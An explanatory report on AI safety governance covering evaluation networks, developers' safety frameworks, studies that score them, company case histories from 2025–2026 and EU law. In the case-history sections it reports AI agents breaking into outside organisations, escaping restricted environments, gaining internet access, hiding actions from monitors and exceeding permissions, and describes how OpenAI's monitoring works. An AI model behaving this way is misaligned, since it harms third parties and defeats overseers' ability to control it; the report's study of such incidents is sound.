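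National institutes also pool some of their work. Their network began in November 2024 with ten members, including Kenya, Japan and the EU but not China, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit, AISI published the network's account of where members agree and disagree about evaluations. In a 2025 exercise, members ran the same safety tests on open-weight models in ten languages. Such exercises let countries with small budgets help design the tests, and can expose weaknesses that English-language testing misses.

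Results for unreleased models are harder to share. NIST records that the American and British institutes jointly tested one before its release, but both had access through the developer. Under the American scheme of 2026, the government's access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, so officials may be unable to tell another member what they found. The tests themselves can be easier to share, although a test that many institutes hold is more likely to leak into training data. To prevent such leaks, NIST opened a test programme in July 2026 that keeps its data away from developers. Kenya could use a similar arrangement to run a shared test on a model as soon as it goes on sale there, without waiting for the American or British government to disclose its pre-release results.

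## What developers have promised, and studies that score the promises

A ministry that cannot test AI models can still read what their developers have promised. Since 2023, companies have made several sets of voluntary commitments, and a dozen have published frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they will assess and manage severe risks from their most capable models. Researchers have scored both the commitments and the frameworks. The scores mostly measure what a company has written down, though they are easily mistaken for measures of how safely it behaves.

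### The main sets of commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to eight commitments with the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangers, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

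Anyone can check whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws, but it is much harder to check whether a company has kept the seventh commitment, under which "companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the government created no mechanism to monitor any of the eight commitments.

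The scope of the commitments changed too. The July text covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company had no obligations for a new model that only matched its rivals'. The September text compared each new model with the same company's previous best, which brought in many more models. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The US government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

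The Seoul commitments of May 2024, which 16 companies initially signed, were more demanding. Each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each company had to define the thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and promise not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The commitments are an if-then commitment for a whole industry, but each company chooses its own thresholds.

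Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign at Seoul, but in December 2024 they were among 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments through a domestic industry alliance. The 17 companies' promises included testing their models for severe threats, setting up safety teams and being more open about what their most advanced models can do.

The G7 countries' code of conduct, from the Hiroshima process of 2023, contains 11 commitments. Companies that join the related reporting framework answer a common set of questions about their practices. The OECD compared the answers in a September 2025 report, which the Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), called one of the first comparative views of how companies govern AI and manage its risks. The common questions make companies easier to compare, but each company describes itself and can answer every question honestly without promising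 to do anything new.

### Who has published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies before they signed at Seoul, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Most other signatories that published a framework did so within weeks of the Paris deadline. The March 2025 edition (METR, 2025) already covered frameworks from Cohere, Nvidia and xAI, although xAI did not finalise its draft until August.

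Four more companies later joined the original 16. In December 2025, METR (2025) counted 12 published frameworks among the 20 signatories.

| | Published by December 2025 | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Original signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Later signatories | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

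The timing suggests that the Seoul commitments had some effect on publication. Nine of the 12 companies published only after the summit, most of them close to the deadline, which would be an odd coincidence if they had planned to publish anyway. The timing doesn't show whether anyone at these companies worked differently afterwards.

The missing frameworks matter less for companies such as IBM and Samsung, which do not compete to build the most capable models. The lack of frameworks from Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, is more serious. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging both companies, along with Alibaba and DeepSeek, to publish a full framework.

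The count also gives very different documents equal weight. Cohere's framework concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory decisions and insecure code. These are real harms, but most are quite different from the severe risks the Seoul commitments were meant to address.

### What the frameworks contain

In its 2025 edition, METR looked for nine elements in the 12 frameworks. All 12 describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, and 11 cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, eight state conditions for halting development, and only seven say the company intends to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. Norfell's one-day test illustrates why that last element deserves more attention.

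Three of the best-known frameworks have changed since then or are about to. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four times by July. OpenAI's current version dates from April 2025, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was working on a new one. Google DeepMind added a new type of threshold in April 2026.

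| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025, in use in September 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that speeds up AI research, sabotage by a model | Biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI that speeds up AI research, misaligned models |
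| Thresholds | A described ability for each risk | High and Critical levels for each risk | Critical capability levels, plus "tracked" levels in some areas |
| Safeguards | Goals in a public roadmap, and reports that estimate the risk from deployed models | Before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Security and release measures, some of them before a model reaches a threshold |
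| Who decides | Company leaders; a trust approves outside reviewers and can request reviews | Company leaders, who can overrule their safety advisers; a board committee oversees them | Unclear which body could stop a release against executives' wishes |
| Exceptions | Whether it pauses depends partly on competitors | It may relax a requirement if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Discretionary wording leaves many steps to the company's judgement |

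For biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. The fixed date is sensible because if OpenAI compared each model with whatever was on the market that year, every new model might add only a little to the last, and none would ever reach the threshold. But the date also makes the threshold harder to test. The Boston laboratory trial compared novices who had language models with novices who had the internet of 2025, while OpenAI's definition calls for a comparison with the tools of 2021.

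Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns AI that doubles the pace of progress, so that two years of advances at the 2018–2024 rate take one year. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026), some readers of the February version thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, so the company clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities. Earlier that month it had acknowledged that ruling out that a previous AI research threshold had been crossed required more subjective assessments than it would like. A regulator deciding whether a company had crossed such a threshold would face the same difficulty with less information.

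The biggest structural difference is between Anthropic and OpenAI. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model's level determines when safeguards are due. *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, shows how OpenAI applied this rule when it placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies more on periodic risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and it separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry. Risk reports can consider evidence that no threshold covers, but outsiders will find it harder to show that Anthropic has broken a promise, because the reports use judgement in place of the older policy's triggers.

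Outside checks are developing unevenly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release, and introduces safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI leaders' decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which is weaker than a duty to consult it.

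The exceptions that let developers relax their commitments in response to competitors are the most contentious part. A developer can reasonably argue that if it holds back a model while a rival releases an equally dangerous one, the public is no safer and the more careful company loses influence. But if every company has this exception, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them. OpenAI tries to limit this problem by committing to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and to announce any such change, which would at least let outsiders see that it had relaxed its commitments.

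### How the studies score companies

Four studies cover most of this topic. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) wrote *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management.

| | Sample | Rubric | Raters | Agreement between raters | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 White House signatories, evidence to December 2024 | 30 yes-or-no indicators | Two, working separately | 75.6% before discussion | Average of 53%, from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) |
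| METR | 12 frameworks, December 2025 | Nine common elements, without scores | Not stated | Not stated | Each element appears in seven to 12 frameworks |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks from 2025 | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0% to 100% | Two split the criteria, two others reviewed the scores | Not stated | Median of 18%, from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies, evidence to 3 June 2026 | 37 indicators in six areas, without fixed weights | Seven experts, not all in every area | Individual grades confidential | From F (three companies) to C+ (Anthropic) |

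Only Wang and colleagues report how often their raters agreed. They describe the rate, 75.6%, as substantial. But companies eventually received a yes on about 53% of the indicators, and two raters who said yes at random that often would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team discussed and settled the 117 scores the raters disagreed on. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. If two careful researchers with the same documents can't agree on whether a company kept its word, the company can claim that it did.

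Some of the high scores in that study mean very little. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, largely because those that made no models for generating them got full marks. Every company got the mark for joining an information-sharing forum, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US government. But only OpenAI and Anthropic got the mark for sharing non-public information with the government.

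Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure fits their company scores, since 11 companies scored zero, three met two of the three indicators and the remaining two can have met only one each. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights well but not disclose how.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum's technical reports may help its members comply, but it is at least as likely that large companies with established safety teams both join such bodies and publish more documents. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether any company acted differently because it had signed.

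Stelling and colleagues used a much stricter standard. They took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored phrases such as "we may consider" lower than firm promises. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and almost none described a way to find risks not yet identified. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero.

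Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees can find the exact passage. This is especially useful for G42, which came third with 24%, because SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but a reader would still want to check those scores first. Their result for Anthropic is out of date because it applies to version 2.2 of a policy the company has since rewritten.

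The Future of Life Institute covers the widest range of evidence, including test results, safety incidents, protection for whistleblowers and military work. Its grades are also the hardest to check, because its experts weigh the indicators as they see fit and nobody outside can see how far they disagreed. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of a C+. OpenAI would probably have kept its C+ if one of the seven experts had graded it a full letter higher in a single area. The difference between OpenAI and Mistral, which scored 0.33, is far too large to explain this way.

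Some of the institute's indicators measure agreement with its own views. A company gains credit for endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A developer could reject the ban for honest reasons and still run excellent tests. The institute also gives credit for completing its survey, which only five of the nine companies did. Its experts have strong opinions too. One of them, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". He may be right, but the grades partly reflect opinion and are not objective measurements.

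Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in all three studies that give scores, although OpenAI is first in one of them. The lower rankings depend more on which evidence each study uses. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework described threats and monitoring after release in more detail. The Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta overall, and AI Lab Watch, an independent tracker, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

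These studies are not fully independent of each other either. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence to grade safety frameworks, though its own experts assigned the grades. Their agreement that frameworks lack measurable thresholds therefore gives a government somewhat weaker evidence than two separate findings would.

### Disclosure and conduct

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a commitment exists, whatever its quality, and that they can't see whether staff follow it. Suppose a developer publishes a framework with clear thresholds, a named risk officer and a promise of outside audits, but sets the thresholds so high that no model will reach them before release and hires an auditor who knows little about AI. SaferAI's rubric would rank this developer far above a rival that publishes two vague pages but tests every model for months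 and delays a release when the results are worrying.

There is some evidence that developers' behaviour differs from what their documents say. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without reporting its test results, despite promising to share such results. The Future of Life Institute includes more evidence of conduct than the other studies do, but it relies mainly on public information and must assume that official reports are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out to business readers that a high grade doesn't certify any particular model.

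The scores can still show that a promise is too vague to enforce, or that a company has removed a clause between two versions. A low score for disclosure also matters in itself to a government without testers, which has little besides company disclosures to rely on. But rising scores would be weak evidence that the risk had fallen, particularly now that companies know what the raters look for.

### Objections and replies

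Google DeepMind objected in 2025 that ratings from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute left out some of its safety work. This is true of SaferAI, which scores only a company's framework, not its research papers or reports on individual models. Stelling and colleagues reply that such papers may describe something a company did once, whereas a framework commits it to continue. They add that including everything would favour the companies that publish most. This seems a good defence of the method, but it means that the score should be presented as a rating of the document, not of the company.

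Disclosure is a harder problem for security, because a developer that explains exactly how it guards its model weights may help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that at least one company had met each of the three indicators for weight security, so the others could disclose more without obvious danger. Anthropic, for instance, had disclosed that it runs a programme to detect insider threats. The same disclosure may carry different risks for companies with different systems, but admitting that such a programme exists seems unlikely to help anyone get past it.

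Developers also defend the flexible wording that lowers their scores. Microsoft argues in its framework that qualitative thresholds offer important flexibility while the science of risk assessment is young. Anthropic reached a similar view after its first year with a policy. It had completed one round of tests three days late and said the delay had made the tests better, so it extended the interval from three months to six. Rigid promises can produce rushed work, but flexible wording also suits a company that simply wants to release its model. Stelling and colleagues therefore give credit on some criteria for outside audits, which would let a company keep its discretion as long as someone independent checks how the company uses it.

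Another complaint is that standards from aviation and nuclear power are too demanding for such a young industry. Cohere, for example, left out the risk of AI systems that act or copy themselves without control, saying that research on it is immature. Stelling and colleagues agree that their standard is aspirational and that low scores may be natural at this stage. But they calculate that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the highest-scoring practice for each criterion that is already in any of the 12 companies' frameworks. No company has shown that it can combine all of these practices.

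Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that each company publish that evidence, perhaps six months after signing. This would take little effort, and raters could spend less time guessing what a promise meant. The published evidence could still be false, so a government that wanted to rely on it would need someone with access to the company to check it.

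## What developers did when their commitments became costly

A safety framework is easy for a developer to follow until it calls for a delay, an expensive safeguard or a cancelled launch. The company's response is then better evidence of the framework's effect than a score for its wording. Anthropic and OpenAI each faced several such decisions between May 2025 and December 2026. Both companies added safeguards when their frameworks called for them and sometimes went further, but Anthropic also withdrew its most demanding promise before it had to keep it.

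These case histories need careful reading. There are only a handful, nearly all from two companies, and they became public because the company announced them or a journalist found out. If a developer skips a promised test and nobody finds out, there is no case to study. The company also supplies most of the facts, and nobody can observe what it would have done without the commitment. If Norfell stops training for two weeks after its agents break into another company, the reason may be its framework, fear of a lawsuit or pressure from its staff. Legal duties could also be the reason. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit new requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026).

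### Safeguards switched on in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic describes biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company turned on the safeguards despite this uncertainty, including classifiers for both users' requests and the model's answers.

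Anthropic's deployment of the classifiers is probably the best evidence that a framework changed a developer's conduct. The company had published its plans for them seven months earlier, in October 2024, and says it developed them to comply with its own policy. Outsiders could also try to get past them, and the company pays people who succeed. But Anthropic judged the burden of the safeguards reasonable, so the case is weaker evidence of what it would do if the burden were greater.

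The security half of the ASL-3 standard is weaker evidence that developers keep costly commitments. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves its security had to stop, leaving out sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. It argued that the main biological danger came from many users getting round the filters, and that a single thief on the staff would not change that danger much. The argument is reasonable, but revising the standard just as Anthropic had to meet it invites the suspicion that the company could not meet the old one, and nobody outside could check.

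Anthropic took a similar precaution in February 2026 with the threshold for AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was much of what it would have had to do if the model had crossed it.

### OpenAI's treatment of Astra

Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached this level for cyberattacks. Without waiting for confirmation, it began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, applied its strictest security rules to the model, and kept many tasks on hold until they met those rules.

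The monitoring begins with detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which need more computing power and examine what the model did and any available reasoning. If an alert suggests that a model has broken through a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

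On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation, its first. It said Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still began releasing the model to selected customers two days later, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

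Astra's later takeovers of AISI's hardest network simulation support OpenAI's judgement of the model's ability, but only OpenAI could check the safeguards it used during development. It is also hard to say how much of this work the framework caused, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face less than four weeks before the August finding, and the company cites both events as reasons. OpenAI says its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and use of models with tools. That gap remained at the time of the attack, when the framework had been in force for 15 months.

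Outsiders could not even tell who was applying the framework. According to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

### The pauses and the shelved release

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Safeguards for Astra could have justified part of this under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the pause covered other models too. OpenAI said that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The company seems to have done more than it had promised, probably more because of an accident than because of the framework.

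Anthropic's behaviour that summer supports this reading. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its models had broken into outside organisations. By then, its policy no longer included a general promise to pause.

OpenAI's second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access on 20 September. The company stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that work resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. A government that relied on the company's September statement would have believed for those three weeks that training was still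 on hold.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from restricted environments, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the repairs, which included moving training and tests into offline environments. The company says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that are harder to exploit, or that the monitors would detect, may remain.

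There is public evidence for one of these discoveries, a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that the agents found the flaw and that Brotli's maintainers issued new versions and a public record of it. Most of the other repairs have no such confirmation. METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

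The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and some work continued during the first. That is a real setback for a company racing its competitors, but it does not show that OpenAI would accept a six-month delay.

Shelving a finished product may have been more expensive. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. The framework's thresholds cover dangerous abilities, not a tendency to exceed permissions, so it is unclear whether any written rule required the decision. OpenAI ran the tests, and outsiders cannot tell how bad the results were. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by early December, which limited the delay to about two months. A company might also withhold a model that exceeds its permissions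 simply because customers would not want it.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy contained a much more demanding promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes it as a commitment to pause. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, makes any promised delay depend on competitors. The new rules apply once a model could greatly accelerate AI research.

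| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
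| A competitor has such a model and weak precautions | No delay |

The policy does not list the last situation, but none of its promises covers it. This is also the situation in which Anthropic would lose the most customers and influence by pausing.

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also doubts that a single company could provide the strongest safeguards it had once envisaged, and cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Ambiguous test results had weakened its case for persuading others to act, and governments had moved slowly. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company referred more directly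 to "heightened competition".

These are serious arguments, but competition was not a surprise. Anthropic says it knew from the start that it probably could not provide the later safeguards alone, and had hoped that governments would help by the time it needed them. Critics concluded that the promise had been worth little. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many informed outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, as Odysseus was bound to his mast.

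Strictly speaking, Anthropic did not breach the promise. It says the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and its board can approve changes to the policy. But people who relied on what employees told them had good reason to feel misled. The case is strong evidence that a company can drop a voluntary promise when it merely expects the promise to become burdensome. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic became less careful, because the new version added regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside review. If Anthropic's argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

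Anyone can verify the change by comparing the published versions. Verifying whether Anthropic follows the new rules will be harder, because they depend on its own estimate of its lead. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies.

Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Version 3.4, from July 2026, states that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the rules do not cover. It also clarifies that Anthropic would not treat the threshold for AI research as crossed if AI tools doubled the pace of progress while other obstacles halved it, because the overall pace would not change. Anthropic reasons that the two effects might continue to cancel out. They might, but the obstacles could also disappear quickly, leaving an extremely capable research tool without the safeguards that the threshold is meant to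 trigger.

### Missed deadlines and permitted exceptions

A promise to publish safety results is one of the easiest to check, because anyone can compare the launch date with the publication date. xAI still missed this commitment with Grok 4, and the press report *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) mentions accusations that OpenAI published its safety test results late. Developers have usually run the tests by launch, so publishing the results should be much less of a burden than a pause. A hospital deciding at launch whether to use a new model can't benefit from a report published a month later.

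Anthropic's review of its first year, published in October 2024, is unusual because the company looked for its own failures. Besides finishing one round of tests late, it had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that its policy specified. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It promised to track compliance better, but removed the fixed margin from the next version of the policy. That change was defensible because the science of testing could not support the margin, but it also made a similar lapse impossible to detect.

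OpenAI's 2025 framework includes an exception for rivals' releases, but OpenAI did not invoke it when announcing its August pause, even though its precautions were taking up time and computing power. This is only modest evidence of restraint, because the exception would let OpenAI respond more weakly next time without breaching the framework.

The 2025 revision also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). A contemporary critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said the document did not state how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". But the critique also praised the new version for covering models that act against their developer's wishes inside the company, an addition that looks wise after the incidents of 2026.

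### Evaluators inside the companies

When only the developer can check a fact, the obvious remedy is to let outsiders verify it. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. An evaluator inside the company can see whether monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it wants to do such work and later signed an agreement with OpenAI, but the timing of the summer's incidents supports its case.

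Anthropic began carrying out its pledge within five weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company had also engaged SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

Accenture is an awkward choice of evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which also pays for the evaluation. Several evaluators had argued in an open letter that firms doing this work should have no other significant business with the developer. METR does not have that problem, but its team is small. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that "six people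 cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Six people can still find serious faults, but if they reported none in an area they had no time to examine, that would be little evidence of safety.

OpenAI moved more slowly and promised less access. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. The public can't tell which account is right, but the dispute could discourage other employees from talking to the evaluators, who depend on their candour.

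OpenAI signed the agreements with its four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge because it does not give them employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI's announcement presented the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord, and did not mention the pledge.

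Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even when evaluators have access, their evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the companies' decisions. Outsiders will learn most about that influence when an evaluator objects to a release that the company wants.

### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to review the audits and make sure problems are fixed. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and attempts by models to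 access systems without permission.

The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) quotes President Trump calling it "morally binding" and notes that it does not appear to apply to the wider industry. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates.

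| Promise | Progress by early December 2026 | Remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluator pledge | METR had started to receive access; SecureBio and Accenture were also engaged | Common standards for access, reporting and funding, unsettled in October |
| OpenAI's evaluator pledge | Agreements with four assessors | Employee-level access |
| White House Accord, six companies | A timetable, and OpenAI's four assessors by its own account | Internal team, outside auditor and control process by 31 December; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |

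The companies also "will aim" to have a committee of independent directors review their compliance by 31 January, which is softer than the other deadlines. The timetable still improves on the White House commitments of 2023, which had no mechanism for monitoring. In January a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is. It will be harder to judge the quality of the audits, because the companies write the standards for their own controls, and those standards are due a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place.

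## Binding national rules and their enforcement record

Companies won't be fined for missing the Accord's deadlines, but the European Union and California have put some of the same precautions into law, as has New York, whose law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws require frontier developers to assess severe risks, describe how they manage them and report serious incidents. They don't set a maximum acceptable risk or require official approval before a model is released. By early December 2026, neither the European Commission nor California had announced a fine under these laws.

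### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sets duties for every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most capable models that could spread widely through the products built on them. The current text of *Article 51*, published by the European Commission, presumes that a model is capable enough for the stricter duties if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

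The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This partly makes up for the fact that the threshold doesn't count computing power used after training. The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold without a new act of parliament.

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect each model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and report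 serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

Most of these terms are open to interpretation. Two competent engineers could disagree about what counts as adequate cybersecurity, and "undue delay" could mean two days or two months.

### The EU code of practice

The code of practice supplies much of the missing detail. According to the news site Arab 48, independent experts wrote it after consulting many parties, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

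A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a framework for severe risks, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and give the AI Office a report on each model. The code also replaces the phrase "without undue delay" with specific deadlines for a first incident report. A signatory must report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within 10 and other serious harm within 15.

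The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. In July 2025 Meta announced that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Mistral had published no frontier safety framework by December 2025. The code requires signatories to send their frameworks to the AI Office, but to publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk, so a company can comply while outside researchers have almost nothing to score.

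If Norfell signs the code, it can cite the code's measures as evidence that it complies with Article 55. Otherwise, it must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. When the Commission sets a fine, it must also take into account a company's commitments under the code.

### Powers and fines in the EU

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

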